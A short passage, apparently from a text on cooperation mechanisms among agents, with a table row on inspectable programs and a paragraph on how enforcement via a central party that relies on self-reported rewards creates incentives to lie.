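| Inspectable programs | The other agent's program | Whoever runs the programs | Neural networks are hard to inspect |

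All of these methods except reputation among regular partners bring back a central party, such as a court or a data supplier. This party has less to do than a VCG coordinator, because it only has to establish what the agents earned and owe. That is fairly easy when rewards are visible, as with the sale of timber. But when rewards include hidden effort or private preferences, the central party has to rely on the agents' own reports, and enforcing the transfers then rewards agents who lie.
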